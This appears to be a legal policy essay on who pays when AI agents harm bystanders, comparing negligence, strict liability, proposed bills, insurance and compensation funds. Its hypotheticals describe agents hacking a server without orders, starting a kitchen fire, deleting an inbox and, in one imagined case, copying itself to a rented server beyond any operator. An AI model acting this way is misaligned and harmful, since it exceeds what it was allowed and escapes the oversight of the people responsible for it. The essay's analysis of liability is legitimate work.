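Suppose an agent is worth £800 a year to its operator and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a stranger £100,000 of harm. For £300 a year, the operator can take precautions that reduce that chance to 0.6 per cent. The precautions lower the average yearly harm from £1,000 to £600. Because this £400 reduction is more than they cost, an operator who skips them is negligent.

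| Operator's choice | His gain under negligence | His gain under strict liability | Society's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run the agent without care | −£200 | −£200 | −£200 |
| Run it with care | £500 | −£100 | −£100 |
| Do not run it | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. If running an agent gains him £500 but causes strangers £600 of harm on average, he will run it, even though society loses £100. Under strict liability he would have to pay the £600, so he would leave the agent off. A court could reach the same result through negligence by holding that it was careless to run the agent at all, but judges seldom ask whether a careful person should have avoided an activity altogether.

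The calculation assumes that the operator knows the risks, can pay the damages and receives all of the agent's benefits. It also assumes that victims cannot reduce the danger, and that every victim sues successfully and recovers exactly what she lost.

One objection to liability without fault is that some victims can protect themselves and would have less reason to do so. If Priya ignored a free security update for her booking server, full compensation would weaken her reason to install the next one. Courts can solve much of this problem by reducing damages for careless victims. The objection hardly applies to Grace, who was upstairs and could not have made Daniel's kitchen safer.

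Operators also don't always receive the full benefit of their agents. Suppose an agent fixes bugs in free software, and the fixes are worth £150 a year to strangers. Society now gains £50 from a carefully run agent, but under strict liability its operator still loses £100 and switches it off. A negligence rule gives the better result here. A legislature could instead subsidise useful agents and keep strict liability, though it would have to work out which agents deserved the money.

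The effect of strict liability also depends on how accurately courts set damages. If they award only £80,000 for every £100,000 of harm, the careful operator expects to pay £480, keeps £20 and runs the agent, even though its expected harm of £600 exceeds the £500 gain. If courts award too much, people may abandon agents that are worth having.

A worse problem arises when victims can't find the operator. If only half find him, under strict liability he pays an average of £500 a year in damages if he is careless and £300 if he is careful. Taking care saves him £200 in damages but costs him £300, so he runs the agent carelessly. Under negligence he would still take care, because a careful operator owes nothing and he would save the full £500. But if victims can both find him and prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, carelessness costs him £250 in damages, which is less than the cost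 of care, so he is careless under negligence too. Strict liability therefore depends more on agent identifiers, while negligence depends more on evidence of what the operator did.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay even for harm that known safety methods could not prevent. That would give them a reason to find better methods, whereas a regulator can require only the precautions it knows about.

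LawAI, a research institute, made a similar argument about SB 1047, a California safety bill. It said developers should ask what would make their systems safe, not how to stop the attorney general from proving they breached their safety plans. It answered the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation by saying that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause. This answer is good if developers also collect the benefits of their systems, but it is weaker when they give a model away.

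Weil also wants punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts, because it could not be made to pay in full. He would therefore have courts charge the company for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, which the developer could never pay for. The expected cost is $10 million. If the same conduct has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that serves as a warning, adding $1 billion to the damages for that accident would make the developer bear that expected cost before the disaster happens. An agent that breaks into Priya's server without orders might be such a warning, because the break-in shows that the developer cannot reliably control the agent.

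Weil's method requires a jury to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the estimate is ten times too high, so is the extra award. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Nine times Priya's $8,000 is $72,000, which would not worry a large developer. A regulator could charge for the risk more directly, but Weil is right that ordinary damages leave it out.

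### Rhode Island's human comparison

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by "an adult human of sound mind". Developers would be liable only if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

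State Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version, described the problem as an AI doing "something harmful that the user never intended", according to What's Up Newp (2025).

The bill resembles vicarious liability more than liability for explosives. It treats the model roughly as an employee and its developer as the employer. If a person who behaved like the agent would have acted knowingly, the court presumes that the agent did too, unless the developer persuades the court otherwise. The developer cannot object that software has no mental states. The presumption would remove the obstacle that defeats Priya's hacking claim and Joan's claim when Daniel's agent invents a dead child.

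Priya might still have to argue that her loss qualifies, because the bill covers only injuries that meet the "actual harm" requirement of a negligence claim. Larkfield would say that a specialist's fee is a purely financial loss. She could answer that the usual bar on such losses limits who owes a duty, not what counts as harm.

The bill excludes defamation, so Ruth gets nothing from it. *Gertz* is a reason to exclude it, because the decision generally forbids American states to impose liability without fault for defamation.

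Grace's claim shows a flaw in the bill. If Daniel could reasonably have anticipated that the agent would use the stove, Larkfield is not strictly liable and Grace must prove negligence. Larkfield could therefore reduce its exposure to strict liability by warning customers about every strange thing its agent might do.

The developer can defend itself by proving either that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. The second defence might cover a delivery robot that failed to see a child whom a careful driver would also have missed. Neither defence should protect the developer of an agent that hacks into a server to book a class, since a careful human assistant would not do that.

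House and Senate committees held the two versions for further study in February and March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025). Representatives introduced a new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), in February 2026. It protects users as well as bystanders and covers small developers as well as large ones. Under this version, the developer escapes strict liability only if the user or a firm that modified the system intended the conduct or negligently caused it, so warnings alone would probably no longer protect Larkfield.

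But the new version of the bill, though meant to help victims, makes both defences absolute, even against claims under existing law. Suppose a cheap sensor would have let the robot see the child. Under ordinary product liability, the family could argue that leaving out the sensor was a design defect. Under the new version, proof that the robot drove as well as a careful human would defeat that claim too, which could leave the family worse off than under existing law.

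### A law for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses a much higher threshold. The bill applies if a developer's models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute compares frontier AI development to blasting and argues that victims cannot prove what happened inside a laboratory.

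| | Rhode Island, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defendant** | Developers of the largest models, including some that fine-tune them | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model |
| **Harm covered** | Injuries to non-users, except defamation | Injuries to anyone, except defamation | Mass casualties, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure |
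| **Threshold** | Training above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million; lower limits for fine-tuning | None | Training above 10²⁶ calculations, plus catastrophic harm |
| **Defences** | The model met the human standard of care, or merely performed badly | The same two, which also defeat claims under existing law | Autonomy and unexpected behaviour are no defence |

The act counts deaths and injuries together over twelve months. If a developer's agents caused separate fires that killed 99 people in a year, and did no other catastrophic harm, none of the families could use the act, but one more death would let all of them claim. Grace could join only if the same developer's models had seriously injured hundreds of others, even though her own injuries would be the same either way. A high threshold makes sense for emergency powers or criminal penalties, but it is a strange way to decide whether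 one injured person gets compensation.

### The two drafts in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft could help Grace if Larkfield had been careful.

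Trahan's approach differs from Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would expose both operators and developers to civil and criminal liability. But developers would be liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is a fault standard. Requiring fault makes sense in a bill that can also lead to prosecution.

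The SAFE AI Act would create federal safety standards for frontier models. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Priya's case looks like a good example, because nobody told the agent to hack her server. Joan would have a harder time claiming under the draft if a criminal had told his agent to imitate her son, because the agent would have done what he intended.

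In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Penalties may deter a developer, but only the liability provision offers compensation to a bystander. Jacobs calls the proposal a floor, so states could give victims stronger protection. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

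### The case for existing lawsuits

The Trump administration also wants developers to pay for harm, but prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Courts can examine accidents that have already happened, so they don't have to guess, as legislatures do, which dangers will matter in two years. Liability also lets developers choose the precautions that work best for their own products.

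Existing law may be more flexible than critics think. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court doesn't need to examine an autonomous car's software to infer fault when the car runs a red light. A court could reason the same way about an agent that leaves a stove on beside a tea towel.

But Bessent's principle goes further than the law he wants to rely on. Existing law often makes creators pay only if they were careless, or if a person knew what was happening. Weil told Bloomberg, in a remark Stanciuc quotes, that an agent could do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A policy of relying on lawsuits would not help the victim in such a case.

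*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October his Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Priya could attach that statement to her letter to Larkfield, but it gives her no right to sue.

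### Immunity in exchange for openness

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would reduce a developer's liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025). VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine such protection with a duty to be open about how models work.

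To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish technical documents about the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail. It could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it missed that deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. It would also have no immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct.

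The best argument for the bill is that professionals can check a tool's work if they know its weaknesses. Clients can already sue a careless professional, and Haykel notes that immunity may encourage companies to be open about their practices. Published test results would also help victims when the immunity did not apply.

Bystanders give up more than clients under this bargain. Suppose an architect uses an AI tool that miscalculates a load, and a balcony falls on Omar. The immunity clause has no exception for claims by strangers, so he could lose his claim against the developer, even one under state law. He never chose the architect or read the documents. If the architect had checked the work carefully, Omar might have nobody to sue. But Lummis's bill would not protect Larkfield from claims by Grace or Priya, because Daniel was not serving a client.

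The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would give frontier developers conditional immunity. They would have to publish plans explaining how they identify critical risks, what they do to reduce them and whether outsiders assess the results. This is close to the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's bill, since the institute most wants strict liability for the largest disasters. Publishing a plan is useful, but it does not compensate the people harmed when the plan fails.

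### Open models and small firms

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, gives up control of the copies and may earn nothing from them. If it were strictly liable for every later use, it might stop publishing, and researchers and small companies would lose a free tool. The economic example supports this concern, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.

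Developers can address some of the risk only before release, however, which is a reason to give them an incentive to do so then. The Future of Life Institute's bill would compromise by holding frontier developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a published model, but only for five years. That limit makes the risk easier to estimate, although a model could still be dangerous after that.

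Small firms have a similar complaint, because a two-person company cannot spread the cost of one accident over a million subscriptions as Larkfield can. Rhode Island's 2025 bill and the institute's bill both exclude small developers by setting computing thresholds. These thresholds protect small firms at their victims' expense, and they may become a poor measure of danger as engineers learn to build more capable models with less computing power.

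Thresholds can also leave accidental gaps. The definitions in Rhode Island's 2025 bill cover copies of a large model whose fine-tuning costs up to $1 million or more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $5 million seems to be left out. The 2026 bill avoids that gap by covering anyone who trains or fine-tunes a system, but it could make a student liable for an experiment.

### Developer or operator?

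Larkfield controls part of the risk through the agent's design, and Daniel controls part through how he uses it. According to Axios, Lior thinks that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

If only Daniel is strictly liable, Larkfield has too little reason to improve the agent, especially if Daniel cannot pay damages. If only Larkfield is liable, it will add the expected cost to the subscription. In the earlier example, an extra £600 would lead a careful operator to cancel an agent worth £500 to him after the cost of care. But because Larkfield cannot tell who is careful, it may charge everyone the same price, and Daniel would then gain nothing by spending £300 on precautions.

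French law offers a way to divide responsibility. It makes the keeper of a thing, meaning whoever has its use, direction and control, liable without fault for damage it causes. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, France's highest civil court reasoned that the person holding a thing might not control its internal condition. Courts later used this idea to hold a manufacturer responsible for an object's structure and its user responsible for its behaviour. Under this approach, Larkfield might be liable for defects in the agent and Daniel for how he used it, though lawyers dispute whether software counts as a thing. It would also be hard to tell whether Larkfield or Daniel decided to heat the flat with a stove.

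Making Larkfield and Daniel strictly liable, jointly and severally, gives Grace two possible sources of payment. But if they then split the cost equally, each has less incentive to prevent harm. A £300 precaution that prevents £400 of harm would save each of them only £200, so neither would take it alone. Their contract could put the whole cost on whichever of them can prevent the harm more cheaply, but Larkfield writes it and might put the cost on Daniel regardless. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, like its product liability bill, would void such a clause if it protected a frontier developer.

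For an agent sold to the public, the better rule would make the developer strictly liable to the bystander and let the developer recover from a careless operator. Daniel would have a reason to take care, and Larkfield would pay for accidents that happened despite his care. Under Rhode Island's 2026 bill, by contrast, Larkfield would escape strict liability if Daniel's negligence caused the agent's conduct, and Grace would have to sue Daniel or prove that Larkfield was also at fault. Under the better rule, Larkfield would pay Grace first and bear the risk that Daniel could not reimburse it.

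## Who pays when the responsible party cannot?

Making Larkfield the first to pay Grace protects her only if Larkfield has money and a court can reach it. Suppose Daniel had instead downloaded a free agent that a hobbyist posted online. Product liability law may exempt the hobbyist, so Grace can sue only Daniel. Her burns and ruined furniture have cost her £100,000, but everything he owns is worth £20,000.

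### Why a poor operator takes less care

In the earlier example, £300 of precautions cut the yearly chance of a £100,000 accident from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, which made them worth buying for an operator who could pay in full. Daniel can't lose more than his £20,000, assuming Grace can't claim his future wages. Under strict liability, he expects to lose £200 a year without the precautions and £120 with them, so he won't spend £300 to save £80. If there is a fire, Grace recovers a fifth of her loss.

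Negligence law does no better here, because avoiding an average bill of £200 isn't worth £300 either.

Businesses sometimes deliberately leave themselves unable to pay. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton held shares, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the state required. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay personally just because the company had too little money. If the legal minimum was too low, it said, the legislature should raise it. A firm could similarly set up a separate company for each of its AI agents.

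With £100,000 of liability insurance, Daniel could pay Grace in full. Whether he would also be careful depends on how the insurer sets his premium. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Operator's position | Yearly cost without care | Yearly cost with care | Is £300 of care worth buying? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Can pay £100,000 himself | £1,000 | £600 | Yes, it saves £400 |
| Owns £20,000, no insurance | £200 | £120 | No, it saves £80 |
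| Insured, premium follows risk | £1,000 | £600 | Yes, it saves £400 |
| Insured, same premium for everyone | £1,000 | £1,000 | No, it saves nothing |

In the last row, the insurer can't tell who is careful, so it charges everyone the same premium. Nobody buys precautions, and the premium settles at £1,000. Daniel would give up his agent, which is worth only £800 a year to him. Someone whose agent was worth £1,500 would keep it, run it carelessly and gain £500. If being careful had cut the premium to £600, that person would have taken care and gained £600. Badly priced insurance still compensates Grace, but it gives Daniel even less reason to be careful than having no insurance, because without insurance he risks his own £20,000.

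Insurers often deal with carelessness by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. That won't work on Daniel, because if he had to pay the first £20,000, precautions would again save him only £80. The insurer has to check that he is taking precautions, for instance by confirming that he has left the permission prompts on.

Daniel is also unlikely to buy adequate insurance unless the law requires it. He gains an average of £600 a year from the agent if he is uninsured and careless. With accurately priced insurance, he would lose £100 a year even if he were careful, because most of the premium would go towards protecting Grace.

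### What insurers cover now

Until recently, few insurance policies mentioned AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from AIUC, a company that certifies and insures agents, describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced. More than 90 per cent of that exposure may be silent, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Silent cover alarms insurers, who never charged for the risk, but it can help victims, because courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it.

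Insurers now have a standard way to exclude harms from generative AI from the general liability policies that businesses carry. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, if they arise out of generative AI. Another removes only the personal and advertising part, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

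Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as any trained system that can create content or responses, including text or code, and an agent built on a language model easily fits. If a letting agency had been running the agent that set fire to Daniel's kitchen, and the agency's insurance policy contained the broadest exclusion, Grace could win her case against the agency and then find that its insurer owed nothing. The agency could argue that a stove fire doesn't "arise out of" a system for generating text. No leading case has yet interpreted the exclusions.

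These forms are for businesses. If Daniel has home insurance, it may cover his liability for injuring a neighbour, as many household policies do. Unless that policy has its own AI exclusion, it may be Grace's best chance of compensation.

Nobody knows yet how many policies contain the new exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expects rapid adoption, though some insurers may hold back because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to a business that uses it everywhere. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It even excludes claims that a firm failed to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

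Lior, who teaches law and advises an insurer, would rather insurers adapt the policies they already sell. She told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that insurers normally wait for a big loss before they fix silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes a risk.

Other insurers are selling cover for the risks that the exclusions remove. In March 2026 HSB, a specialty insurer, launched an AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses. It pays for legal defence, settlements and judgments when outsiders claim for bodily injury, property damage, libel or invasion of privacy, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. Insurers that offer the policy in partnership with HSB can themselves approve limits of up to $100,000. A policy with a $100,000 limit would not quite cover Grace's loss. It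 might pay Priya nothing, because a specialist's bill for securing a hacked server is not an injury and, on many readings, is not property damage either.

Insurance can pay far less for an AI claim than the policy's headline limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 on such a claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by intruders, so they may not pay when a company's own agent deletes records using a valid password.

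Even when the cover is good, a victim usually can't claim directly from the insurer. The policy is a contract between the insurer and the operator, so privity is again an obstacle for Grace. In most American states she would first need a judgment or settlement against the operator, though Wisconsin lets many victims sue the insurer without one. France gives victims a general right to claim directly. In England, if Daniel went bankrupt, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 would transfer his rights under the policy to Grace. She would get only the rights he had, so the policy's limit and exclusions would bind her, and the insurer might refuse to pay because he had lied about the agent on his application.

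### What Anthropic told its investors

Large developers have far more money than Daniel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. It could pay claims like Grace's and Priya's thousands of times over.

Anthropic told investors that agents could be an expensive legal problem. In a version of its prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), the company said customers and users may bring claims over agents that go rogue. The liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The caps offer no protection against claims by bystanders. The company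 also said it is unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

In its public S-1 filing, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings because shareholders may sue over an omission, so the warning is not a forecast. It still gives reason to doubt that private insurance would cover the largest losses. AIUC's report includes a scenario with about $100 billion of direct losses, which would use up most of Anthropic's cash.

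### How compulsory motor insurance works

British drivers have had to insure against injuring other people since 1930. The cover must now be unlimited for injuries and at least £1.2 million for property damage. The amount of cover required matters as much as the duty to insure. Ohio requires only $25,000 for each injured person, which would leave someone with Grace's burns to bear most of the loss.

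A road accident victim in Britain can claim directly from the driver's insurer. The insurer generally has to pay her even if it could have refused to pay the driver, for instance because he was drunk or lied on his application form. It can then try to recover the money from him.

If the driver is uninsured or cannot be traced, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays. Every motor insurer must belong to the bureau and contribute to it, so insured drivers fund these payments through their premiums. When the vehicle is untraced, the bureau normally pays for damaged property only if somebody was also significantly hurt, because people could otherwise invent accidents to claim for damage that happened some other way.

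The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 adapts the system to cars with no human driver. If an insured car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the owner knowingly failed to install a critical software update, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner.

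A similar rule for agents would spare Grace most of her work. She would only have to show that Daniel's agent started the fire, and his insurer would pay her before arguing with the developer about the missing permission prompt. The insurer is much better placed to have that argument because, after paying 200 claims over the same product, it would know more about its faults than any single victim could, and it could afford the experts.

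### What agents don't have

Motor insurance relies on systems that governments and insurers built over decades. Every car has a number plate and an entry in a public register, while agent registries are new and mostly voluntary. Police cameras in Britain read the plates and check them against a database of insured vehicles, but nobody runs a similar check for uninsured agents on the internet. Websites and payment companies could demand proof of insurance before dealing with an agent, but an agent that posts lies on its own blog would never have to show it.

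Insurers also have records of millions of car accidents, so they know roughly how much more a 19-year-old will cost them than a 50-year-old. They have little data on agents. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* describes how an agent running on OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the record was thin and such agents don't behave the same way every time. Even good records would go out of date quickly, because a developer may replace the model behind an agent twice in a year.

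A law requiring insurance would also have to specify what is insured. A car can be in only one place, but Daniel can start 500 copies of his agent in a minute, and making him buy 500 policies would be absurd. The law would probably have to require coverage for the operator instead, taking into account how many agents he runs and what they can do.

### Should the law require cover?

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, combined with strict liability for some harms. They argue that a mandate would guarantee victims a minimum level of protection, as motor insurance does, and that premiums tied to safety standards would reward careful developers. Three of the seven authors work for a Japanese insurance group, which stands to gain from such a mandate.

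The European Parliament made a more detailed proposal in 2020. It would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The European Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew.

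California requires companies that test self-driving cars to show they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own money. The EU, the UK and the United States do not appear to have a general requirement of this kind for software agents.

Even if insurers could price one operator's risk, they would struggle to cover thousands of operators who all depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a £100,000 claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing £10 million, and there is very little chance of more than 130. Suppose instead that the only risk is a faulty update that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and causes a £100,000 claim against every operator. The average cost is still £10 million a year, but in the year of the faulty update the insurer owes £1 billion.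 Premiums of £1,000 per operator would match the average cost but cover only 1 per cent of that year's claims.

This worry is realistic because insurers' unmodelled risk is concentrated on a few model providers, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out. AIUC's report compares the problem to terrorism insurance. After insurers lost more than $40 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, they restricted cover until governments agreed to share the largest losses. Rosanes notes that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overstated and point to its commercial interest in selling AI cover. AIUC does have that interest, but it doesn't change how large the losses from a shared failure would be.

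A government could share the cost of disasters above a threshold, as it does for terrorism. Taxpayers would then carry a risk that developers created, unless the government charged developers for the guarantee. Correlated losses are therefore a better reason to cap private insurers' total liability than to let operators go uninsured. But if a faulty update started a thousand kitchen fires in one night, each victim would be in much the same position as Grace, and the cap could leave all of them without full compensation.

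Compulsory cover could also shut out small operators, because insurers have to assess and bill every customer. If that costs £150, an agent that saves Daniel £100 a year isn't worth insuring, even if it only sorts his email. Legislators could require cover only for agents that can seriously harm strangers, for instance by controlling appliances, spending money or publishing on their own.

They could also let a developer buy one policy for all its customers and add the cost to the subscription. Larkfield can see its customers' settings, so it could charge more to those who turn off the permission prompts, giving them a financial reason to be careful. This would suit most people who use commercial agents, but it would not cover people who run downloaded models at home, some of whom will be judgment-proof.

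Supporters of insurance also hope that it will make agents safer. Kvist, of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that the labs' voluntary commitments don't work, and he offered insurance as an alternative to both. His company has written a standard for agents, AIUC-1, which he compares to the security certificates that software firms show to corporate buyers. An insurer loses its own money if it certifies a bad agent, so it has more reason to judge agents carefully than an inspector who is paid either way.

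In a 2022 article on regulation by insurance, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer that has sold £100,000 of cover loses the same amount whether the agent causes £100,000 of harm or £10 million. It also pays only when someone claims, so an agent that wrongly rejects applicants like Elena, who never find out why, costs its insurer nothing. For these harms, an inspector with legal powers would be more useful than an insurance premium.

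### No-fault funds

Insurance pays only when victims can find someone who is both liable and insured. When they can't, a no-fault fund can help, because it compensates them without requiring proof of who was to blame.

American vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a dose against measles, mumps and rubella. The money goes to a compensation programme that Congress created in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Someone injured by a covered vaccine must normally apply to this programme before suing the manufacturer. She doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. If her injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it.

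In return, she can get no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. She may reject the award and sue, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the statute blocks claims over a vaccine's design. The programme is good for people with modest claims because it usually pays their lawyers a reasonable fee even if they lose, provided they had reasonable grounds for claiming. Lawyers can therefore afford to take cases that would not be worth bringing in an ordinary court.

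Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, so victims would depend on Congress to provide any more. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their defences, so victims don't need to prove fault.

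This scheme worked well for people with small claims after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers opened an office nearby within days and paid evacuated families' living expenses. Few of those families would have sued over expenses that small. Operators also learned that one badly run plant could lose them all money and public trust, and that year they set up their own body to inspect one another's plants. AI developers who shared the cost of each other's accidents might take a similar interest in how their competitors test hacking agents.

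A fund for people harmed by agents could start small. If developers paid $1 a year for each of 10 million customers, the fund could pay 1,000 claims as large as Priya's $8,000 and still have $2 million for running costs. Priya would have to show that an agent had broken into her server and what the repair had cost, but not whose agent it was or what Daniel knew.

Any business with a broken server could blame an agent, and a human hacker may leave much the same traces. The fund would therefore need to list the harms it covers and the evidence it accepts, as the vaccine programme does. It would also be bad at deciding disputes that require judgment, such as whether an agent had undervalued Elena's experience. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers alike, which repeats the problem with flat premiums. The fund could correct this by raising the levy for developers whose agents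 cause more claims, and by recovering its money from any wrongdoer it can identify.

Congress designed the vaccine and nuclear schemes to protect an industry as well as the people it might injure, and AI developers would probably ask for limits on lawsuits in exchange for their contributions. A bystander would do better with a fund that paid small claims quickly, as British banks do for scam victims, and left her free to sue for the rest of her loss. The court would deduct what she had already received.

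### Could the agent pay?

Some writers want agents to have their own money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes giving them identities and cryptocurrency wallets that don't depend on any human. An agent with no savings could use a public reputation score as security, and the score would fall if it defaulted. Contracts written in computer code would hold a payment until the agent finished the job.

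These proposals protect people who deal with an agent, because they can check its reputation score or require a deposit first. Grace never dealt with the agent that burned her, so nobody had set aside money to compensate her, and lowering the agent's score would not cover her medical bills.

The law is also an obstacle to making the agent itself pay. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that no jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats an AI system as a legal person, so a court will treat an agent's wallet as belonging to some person or company. Legislators could make agents legal persons, as they once did with companies. But if Daniel could then say that the agent was responsible and he was not, Grace would be suing a defendant with perhaps £50, far less than the $10,000 of insurance that each of Carlton's taxi companies had.

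A bond is more practical. The operator deposits money with an independent third party, which pays it out to anyone the agent harms. To protect Grace fully, Daniel would have to lock up £100,000 that he doesn't have. If somebody lent it to him at 5 per cent, the bond would cost him £5,000 a year, while accurately priced insurance would cost £600 to £1,000. Insurance is cheaper because one pool of money can cover thousands of operators who won't normally all need it at once. A bond of a few thousand pounds might still be worth requiring, since it could settle claims the size of Priya's without a lawsuit.

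Bonds and insurance need an operator to pay for them. Lopez's imaginary agent Lucy, which controls its own wallet and has copied itself to a rented server, has no operator. Courts have an old procedure for property whose owner is unknown. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the wine was formally the defendant. The court could decide who was entitled to the casks, but it did not hold the casks responsible for anything.

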